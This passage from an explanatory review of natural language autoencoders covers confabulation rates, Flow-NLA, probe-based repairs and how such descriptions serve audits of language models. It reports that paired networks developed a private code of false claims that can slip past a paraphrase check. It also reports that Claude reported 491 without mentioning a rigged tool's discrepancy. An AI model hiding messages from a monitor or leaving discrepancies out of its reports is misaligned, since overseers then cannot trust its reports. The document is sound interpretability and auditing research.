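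Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data with known correct descriptions. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed a private code: the verbalizer wrote something false that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on the false wording far less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But a code made of false claims could go undetected in that test, because a good translation repeats the false claims.

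A verbalizer can also score well by repeating the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. The figure may differ for other models, but it shows that an NLA could score in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report without revealing anything a reader couldn't already see in the text.

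NLA descriptions can do more than repeat the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalizers had never seen these versions of the models. The verbalizers could have guessed the word from the hints, so the result does not show that the word itself was in every activation.

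### Auditing and repairing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that NLAs often invent details. They recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens instead of trusting individual claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released. A language model divided the descriptions into claims and compared each with the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a passage about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA invented three other names.

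An unsupported claim may still be true of the target model, which might predict a word that appears nowhere in the text. The descriptions were also useful despite their errors. A judge who saw only the description could pick the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But quoting a single sentence from an NLA as a finding about the model is very risky.

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They think part of the problem is how the reconstructor is scored. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the other two average to zero. The best single guess of length 1 therefore still has an expected squared error of 2, the same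 as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" identifies the original as (1, 0). The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

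| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, but most of its claims still lacked support.

Bazzani and Mossing tried other repairs. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of earlier tokens, and finished with a short round of training in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The resulting NLA did better on most of their tests. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One described a text about a Korean language programme as an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". With longer training, descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved a maths problem or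 when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving.

Even an accurate description of a model's internal state may not explain what the model does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behaviour by language models and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misreported the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. An AI agent then had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Neither an NLA nor an SAE improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone.

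This is probably because the descriptions mention the relevant factors without connecting them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text included an explicit statement that one factor caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The agent could not run interventions, which many defenders of SAEs and NLAs consider their best use. But for someone who only reads the explanations, the NLA's fluent English was no better than a list of labels.

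Dingeto's repair changes the target model itself. During training, extra linear predictors train it to store chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In the small model Pythia-160M, this raised the share of the NLA's stated words that were true from 6% to 44%. A separate probe also distinguished true claims from false ones much more reliably, even when an adversary edited the descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high.

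With 64 chosen words, the loss in performance was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 it was clear. The method protects only facts that someone chose in advance, and it cannot be used on a finished model unless the developers train that model further. It also shows which facts the model stores, but not whether the model uses them. In Dingeto's tests, changing the stored facts barely affected the model's behaviour.

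### Easier to read, harder to inspect

| Approach | Extra networks | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Two matrices for each layer, and a labeller | Why training produced these latents, and what the error contains |
| The target model's neurons | A labeller | Attention, weak activations, and patterns across many neurons |
| A model built to be readable | A labeller | Models that already exist, including the most capable ones |
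| NLA | Two large language models | How the verbalizer arrived at its sentences |

An NLA's description is easier to read than a list of SAE latents, but the network that produced it is much harder to inspect. Researchers can calculate exactly how an SAE turned an activation into a latent's strength, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given sentence, or whether the verbalizer added an inference of its own.

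An NLA is also much larger than an SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, a full verbalizer and a reconstructor with two thirds of the layers would together have more than 4 billion parameters, at least 12 times as many as the widest SAE in the earlier table. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

Interpreting individual neurons partly avoids this trade, because the only extra network is the one that labels them. But a neuron's description covers only a small part of the computation, while an NLA can describe a whole situation in a sentence.

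An auditor can combine a readable method with one that is easier to inspect. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to add numbers using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph then showed that a latent for numbers ending in 91, which was active before the tool replied, influenced the answer more than a latent for the tool's 92. The graph did not use the NLA's descriptions, so it was a real check on the NLA, but the graph's latents came from yet another trained network.
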